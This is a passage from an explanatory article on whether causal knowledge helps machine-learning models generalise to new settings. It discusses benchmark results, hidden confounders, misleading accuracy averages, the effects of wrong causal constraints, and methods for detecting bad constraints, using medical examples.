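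In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, on both familiar and new groups. Their accuracy also fell no more on new groups than that of the causal models, except in the hospital mortality task, where the causal models lost less because they predicted the same outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had such features. Methods that search for shared relationships never did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

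These results suggest that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, but as Nastl and Hardt say, the results do not contradict the theory itself. Five features out of 7,491 can hardly include every direct cause of death in a hospital, and in seven of the tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Nastl and Hardt also acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features and that hidden confounders may affect the relationships.

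To check for such mistakes, Nastl and Hardt removed or added one feature at a time and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, produced sets that clearly beat using all the features. Those sets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result.

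They offer a simple reason why using all the features might work. If the groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same risk in every group, then the best predictor for one group is the best for all of them. A model with enough data and features comes close to that predictor without causal knowledge.

Causal predictors can still transfer well. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that takes only direct causes as inputs. It was trained on younger patients and was still accurate on those aged 76 and over. Nastl and Hardt point to earlier research suggesting that causal methods help predict hospital deaths after a change of record system and pneumonia deaths outside hospital.

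### Hidden confounders that shift

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the results to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between settings. In a task about who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the stamps, but the data do not record those policies.

An invented example shows why such a shift can favour a model with the wrong causal relationship. Suppose that each extra unit of a drug raises a patient's health score by 1, and that sicker patients get more of it:

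health = 50 + dose − 2 × severity.

Three hospitals have average severities of 0, 5 and 10 and give average doses of 0, 5 and 10, so their average health is 50, 45 and 40. If nobody records severity and doses vary little within each hospital, a model trained on data from all three learns that health falls by about 1 for each extra unit of the drug. This is Simpson's paradox again, since health rises with the dose within every hospital.

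Suppose a fourth hospital has a severity of 15 and gives doses of 15. The model predicts a health score of 35, which is correct. If an expert forced the model to use the true slope of +1 and fitted it to the same three hospitals, it would predict 40 + 15 = 55, which is 20 points too high. The model with the wrong slope predicts better here, but a doctor who read it as advice and cut the dose by one unit would lower the patient's health by 1.

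Reddy and colleagues demonstrated the paradox in a simulation. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and so did IRM and two other methods designed for distribution shift. The direction came out right once the model also received summary statistics for each setting, such as the average input. In the hospital example, the average dose reveals the severity, so a model could learn

health = 50 + dose − 2 × (hospital's average dose).

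This has the correct slope for a patient's own dose and also predicts 35 for the fourth hospital. In the simulation, recording a proxy for the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

They also present a theorem, which *When Shifts Happen*, the 2026 conference version, repeats. It concerns a hidden confounder that influences both the features X and the outcome Y, where either the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features:

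I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

In this equation, I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ŷ is the prediction, φ(X) is what the network extracts from the features, and E is the setting. The first term on the right measures how informative the extracted features are within each setting, and the second measures the information that the network extracts but does not use. The equation implies that a network should learn the relationship in each setting instead of searching for one that all the settings share.

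This is too strong as an exact equation. Suppose the features and the outcome are almost unrelated within each of two states, but both tend to be high in one state and low in the other. The first term is close to zero, yet a model trained on both states can predict the outcome fairly well because the features indicate which state a person lives in. The practical advice doesn't depend on the equation, and the hospital example supports that advice.

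The evidence that hidden confounders explain the benchmark results is also incomplete. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight of the tasks and took their presence as a sign of hidden confounding. One measure was how much information the setting adds about the outcome once the features are known. They report values of around 2 for seven of the tasks, which must be wrong because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

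Their accuracy figures are more useful. The table shows average accuracy in new settings for the three sets of features that Nastl and Hardt used. Group DRO minimises the error of the worst-off group.

| Model | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
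| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For boosted trees, moving from the causal to the arguably causal features raised accuracy by almost 7 points, and including all the remaining features added only 0.3. For the ordinary neural network, the remaining features reduced accuracy slightly. Most of the gain therefore came from possible causes that the strict selection had left out. Reddy and colleagues averaged over random settings without tuning each model, so differences of half a point may mean little. Even so, someone who restricts a network to known causes probably loses more by missing real causes than by including a few doubtful ones.

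Boosted trees did best with every set of features. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, attributes part of this success to the trees' ability to infer stable settings from the data, which makes them less sensitive to hidden confounders.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy is a poor test of a constraint meant to prevent rare, severe failures. Suppose a constraint corrects the prediction for one patient in 200. On a test set of 2,000 patients, it fixes 10 predictions and raises accuracy by half a percentage point. If accuracy is around 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so the benefit could easily go unnoticed. Accuracy also gives the same weight to failing to predict a death as to raising a false alarm.

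*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes a spurious correlation harmful. On such benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. Researchers cannot measure the benefit of removing a spurious correlation if the correlation still holds in the test set.

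Averages can also hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Models that were more accurate on images from the first four collections were usually more accurate on the new images too (a correlation of 0.86). They then searched the new images for a subset where this pattern reversed, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including diseases of the lining of the lungs.

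A pattern can reverse in three-quarters of the data without reversing overall. Suppose that model A gets 80% of the images in this larger set right and 50% of the rest, while model B gets 78% and 70%. Model A is better on the larger set, but its overall accuracy is 73%, compared with 76% for model B.

The researchers chose these images because they reversed the pattern, so the set isn't a natural group of patients. They did confirm the reversal on models not used in the search, and random sets of the same size did not show it. The size of the problem also varied, and in a collection of photographs and drawings they could find at most 250 such images out of 3,929. They did not test whether a causal constraint would have fixed any of the failures.

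### Safer decisions with a worse score

Another difficulty with the asthma constraint is that a model scores better on the test records by behaving in the way the constraint is meant to prevent. In the invented figures from earlier, a tenth of patients have asthma. In the records, 6% of asthmatics and 11% of other patients died, but 20% of the asthmatics would die without intensive care. Suppose a hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 8% and still gives intensive care to the asthmatics it admits.

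| Model | Risk given to asthmatics | Risk given to others | Squared error on the records | Deaths of asthmatics per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6% | 11% | 0.0938 | 20 |
| Asthma may not lower the risk | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.0940 | 6 |
| Correct risk without intensive care | 20% | 11% | 0.0957 | 6 |

The unconstrained model has the lowest error but leads to 14 extra deaths. The model that encodes the true danger has the highest error. The constrained model also can't rank patients, because it gives them all the same risk. A developer who compared the three models by their error on test records would choose the most dangerous one.

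The constraint does not make every decision safe. If the hospital sent home anyone with a risk below 10.8%, the constrained model would send the asthmatics home with everyone else, while the third model would still admit them. Comparing the models properly requires estimating the outcomes of the decisions each would lead to, and the records do not contain those outcomes.

Unfortunately, wrong constraints often lower measured accuracy too.

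### Wrong knowledge imposed on purpose

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) deliberately gave networks incorrect constraints. One test used photographs of toys in which the lighting was correlated with the type of toy. The network had to recognise toys under a different pattern of lighting, so it should not rely on the lighting.

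They used the MMD penalty, which makes the network's outputs for differently lit images follow the same distribution. As with text, the right comparison depends on what causes what. The type of toy influenced the lighting, so the penalty should compare only images of the same type. Those images should also come from the same source, because the training images came from several sources with different toys.

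| Images the penalty compares | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| All images | 72.7% |
| Images from the same source | 76.2% |
| Images of the same type of toy | 79.7% |
| Same type and same source (correct) | 85.4% |

Every incorrect version of the penalty did worse than the correct one but better than no penalty. However, the researchers chose the penalty weight and other settings using validation images that resembled the test images, and real users seldom have such validation images. Accuracy fell below 40% when they increased the weight of an incorrect penalty, but the correct penalty was not sensitive to its weight in this way.

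Confidence in a wrong constraint therefore makes the damage worse. Someone who is sure of a rule will give it a large weight or build it into the network, so it cannot be corrected by the data, as in the earlier overdose example.

In a harder test by Kaur and colleagues, the lighting depended on the type of toy while the camera angle varied independently. When they specified these roles the wrong way round, accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 69.6% with the correct roles and 64.0% with ordinary training, so the mistake removed most of the benefit. They also prove that no single independence condition is right for every kind of shift, so a developer can't avoid working out the causal relationships by always using the same penalty.

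One wrong arrow in a causal graph can affect many constraints. In *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy*, Rabaey, De Boom and Demeester (2022) trained a network with a penalty for violating the independence relations in a graph. For example, if the graph implies that breathlessness is independent of smoking once the diagnosis is known, the network's prediction of breathlessness for a given diagnosis should not change when smoking does. A graph with only seven yes-or-no variables produced 191 such relations. The correct graph improved the network's estimates, particularly for rare combinations of symptoms.

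If the causal graph omits a real arrow, it can imply false independence relations, which the penalty then imposes on the network. Adding a false arrow can only remove independence relations, so the network gets less guidance but can still learn the true relations from data.

Reversing cause and effect does more damage than presenting an indirect cause as a direct one. *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* (2023) reports how false causal statements affected an algorithm that learns graphs from data. Statements that reversed cause and effect made the algorithm add many false arrows and reverse some others. Presenting an indirect cause as a direct one also added arrows, but it reduced the number of reversed ones because it kept the variables in the right order. An expert who knows the order of events but not every step between them can therefore still help.

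### Where causal knowledge comes from

Real datasets don't include a list of the true causes, so the error rates of different sources of causal knowledge are hard to compare. Discovery algorithms are the easiest to assess, because anyone can run them on data where some of the causes are obvious.

Nastl and Hardt ran three well-known algorithms on their benchmark. Invariant causal prediction found causes in one of the six tasks it ran on, the PC algorithm in four of 14, and fast causal inference in one of 14. The algorithms selected few features, and no selection beat the arguably causal features. The PC algorithm also labelled the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

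Invariant causal prediction often returns no features because it is conservative. It looks for every set of features that predicts the outcome equally well across different settings, then keeps only the features that appear in all of those sets. If the settings are too similar, many sets pass and they may have no feature in common. If the method's assumptions hold, the features it reports are real causes, but a network restricted to them would lack most of the relevant inputs.

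Experts can say more, but they are often unsure which way causation runs. In the diabetes task, Nastl and Hardt were confident that four of the 25 features were causes and six were effects. Another 13 might have been causes, effects or both.

Experts also learn from data and may pass on its confounding. Kancheti and colleagues list shapes that experts could supply as priors, including a J-shaped link between alcohol and heart disease, in which moderate drinkers do better than non-drinkers. Some people stop drinking because they are ill, which can make non-drinkers look less healthy than not drinking would make them. A network forced to reproduce the curve could then have the same fault as the one that learned the asthma rule, even though the curve came from an expert.

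A randomised trial is the best protection against hidden confounders, because chance decides who gets the treatment. But its result may hold only under the trial's conditions. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller school classes improved results in Tennessee but helped much less in California. One possible reason is that a state has to hire many inexperienced teachers if it shrinks all its classes at once. Class size could have the same effect in both states when teachers are equally good, but a constraint based on the total effect in Tennessee would mislead a school in California.

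Language models can suggest causes that a team has overlooked. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list possible hidden confounders for several data sets. For the food stamps data, the suggestions included state economic policies. Such a list is useful for deciding what to record, but a plausible suggestion is not evidence that the confounder exists or of how strong it is.

### Catching a bad constraint

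The simplest check on a constraint is to compare validation error with and without it. Correct constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly. When Kancheti and colleagues removed the direct effect of race on predicted medical care, accuracy fell from 86.27% to 86.04%. A sharp drop in accuracy is a reason to re-examine the constraint.

But some mistakes don't show up in validation error. The table uses the earlier example, where X causes Y and Y causes S, with the variance of X also set to 1. It shows a model's squared error under each of four pieces of advice, first on ordinary validation data and then after a fault adds 2 to S.

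| Advice to the model | Validation error | Error after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None, so it uses X and S | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Use only X, the cause (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use only S, because S causes Y (wrong) | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Use only X, and never let it raise the prediction (wrong) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The wrong sign doubles the error compared with the correct one, so validation would probably expose it. But the graph with the reversed arrow has a lower validation error than the correct graph, so anyone using that error to choose between them would pick the wrong one and learn of the mistake only when the instrument failed.

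A large Lagrange multiplier has the same weakness as a rise in validation error, but it shows which of many constraints to investigate first. One can also increase the penalty weight step by step and check whether accuracy collapses, as Kaur and colleagues found it did under an incorrect penalty. But they measured accuracy on new images. On data that share the misleading pattern, a correct constraint could cause a similar fall.

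Contradictions within the graph are another clue, and finding them doesn't require labelled data from the new setting. In *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning*, statements that reversed cause and effect produced many more quasi-circles, which are closed patterns of arrows, while other kinds of false statement did not. A sudden increase in quasi-circles after an expert adds an arrow suggests that the arrow points the wrong way.

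Data from several settings allow a more direct test. If a drug appears to help in some hospitals and harm in others, either its effect varies or a hidden confounder is distorting the estimates. It is hard to justify a single constraint without finding out which. Agreement between hospitals is weaker evidence, because they may all share the same bias. If they all send asthmatics to intensive care, asthma will look protective in every hospital.

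The best evidence comes from the setting where people will use the model. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) shows how a few labelled cases from that setting can make up for incomplete causal knowledge. In its example, a model must predict skin cancer in a new population with a different range of skin tones. An expert knows two causes of the disease and knows that one symptom will look different, but isn't sure whether a second will. The expert can train one model with the second symptom and one without it on the plentiful data from the original population, then compare them on the labelled cases from the new one.

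Their procedure first trains a simple model on some of the new cases alone and discards any candidate that differs too much from it. If no candidate survives, it uses the simple model, so wrong causal knowledge can do only limited harm. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates and repeatedly discards those that differ too much from the combination. For linear regression, the number of new cases it needs is roughly proportional to

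log(number of candidates) / Δ,

where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the others. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably manage with substantially fewer.

In the example with X and S, a fault of 2 units gives errors of 1 and 1.5, a gap of 0.5. A fault of 1.5 units gives errors of 1 and 1.06, so the comparison requires about eight times as many new cases. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may be much less efficient, because the number of cases needed can grow with 1/Δ², a 64-fold increase in this example. Large shifts are therefore the easiest to detect, and they are also where causal knowledge helps most. When the shift is small, it may be impossible to tell which model is better, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

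It would be unethical to send asthmatics with pneumonia home just to collect data on them. A hospital might instead use records of asthmatics who missed intensive care because every bed was full. But staff would probably have given the last beds to the sickest patients, so even these records could make asthma look safer than it is.
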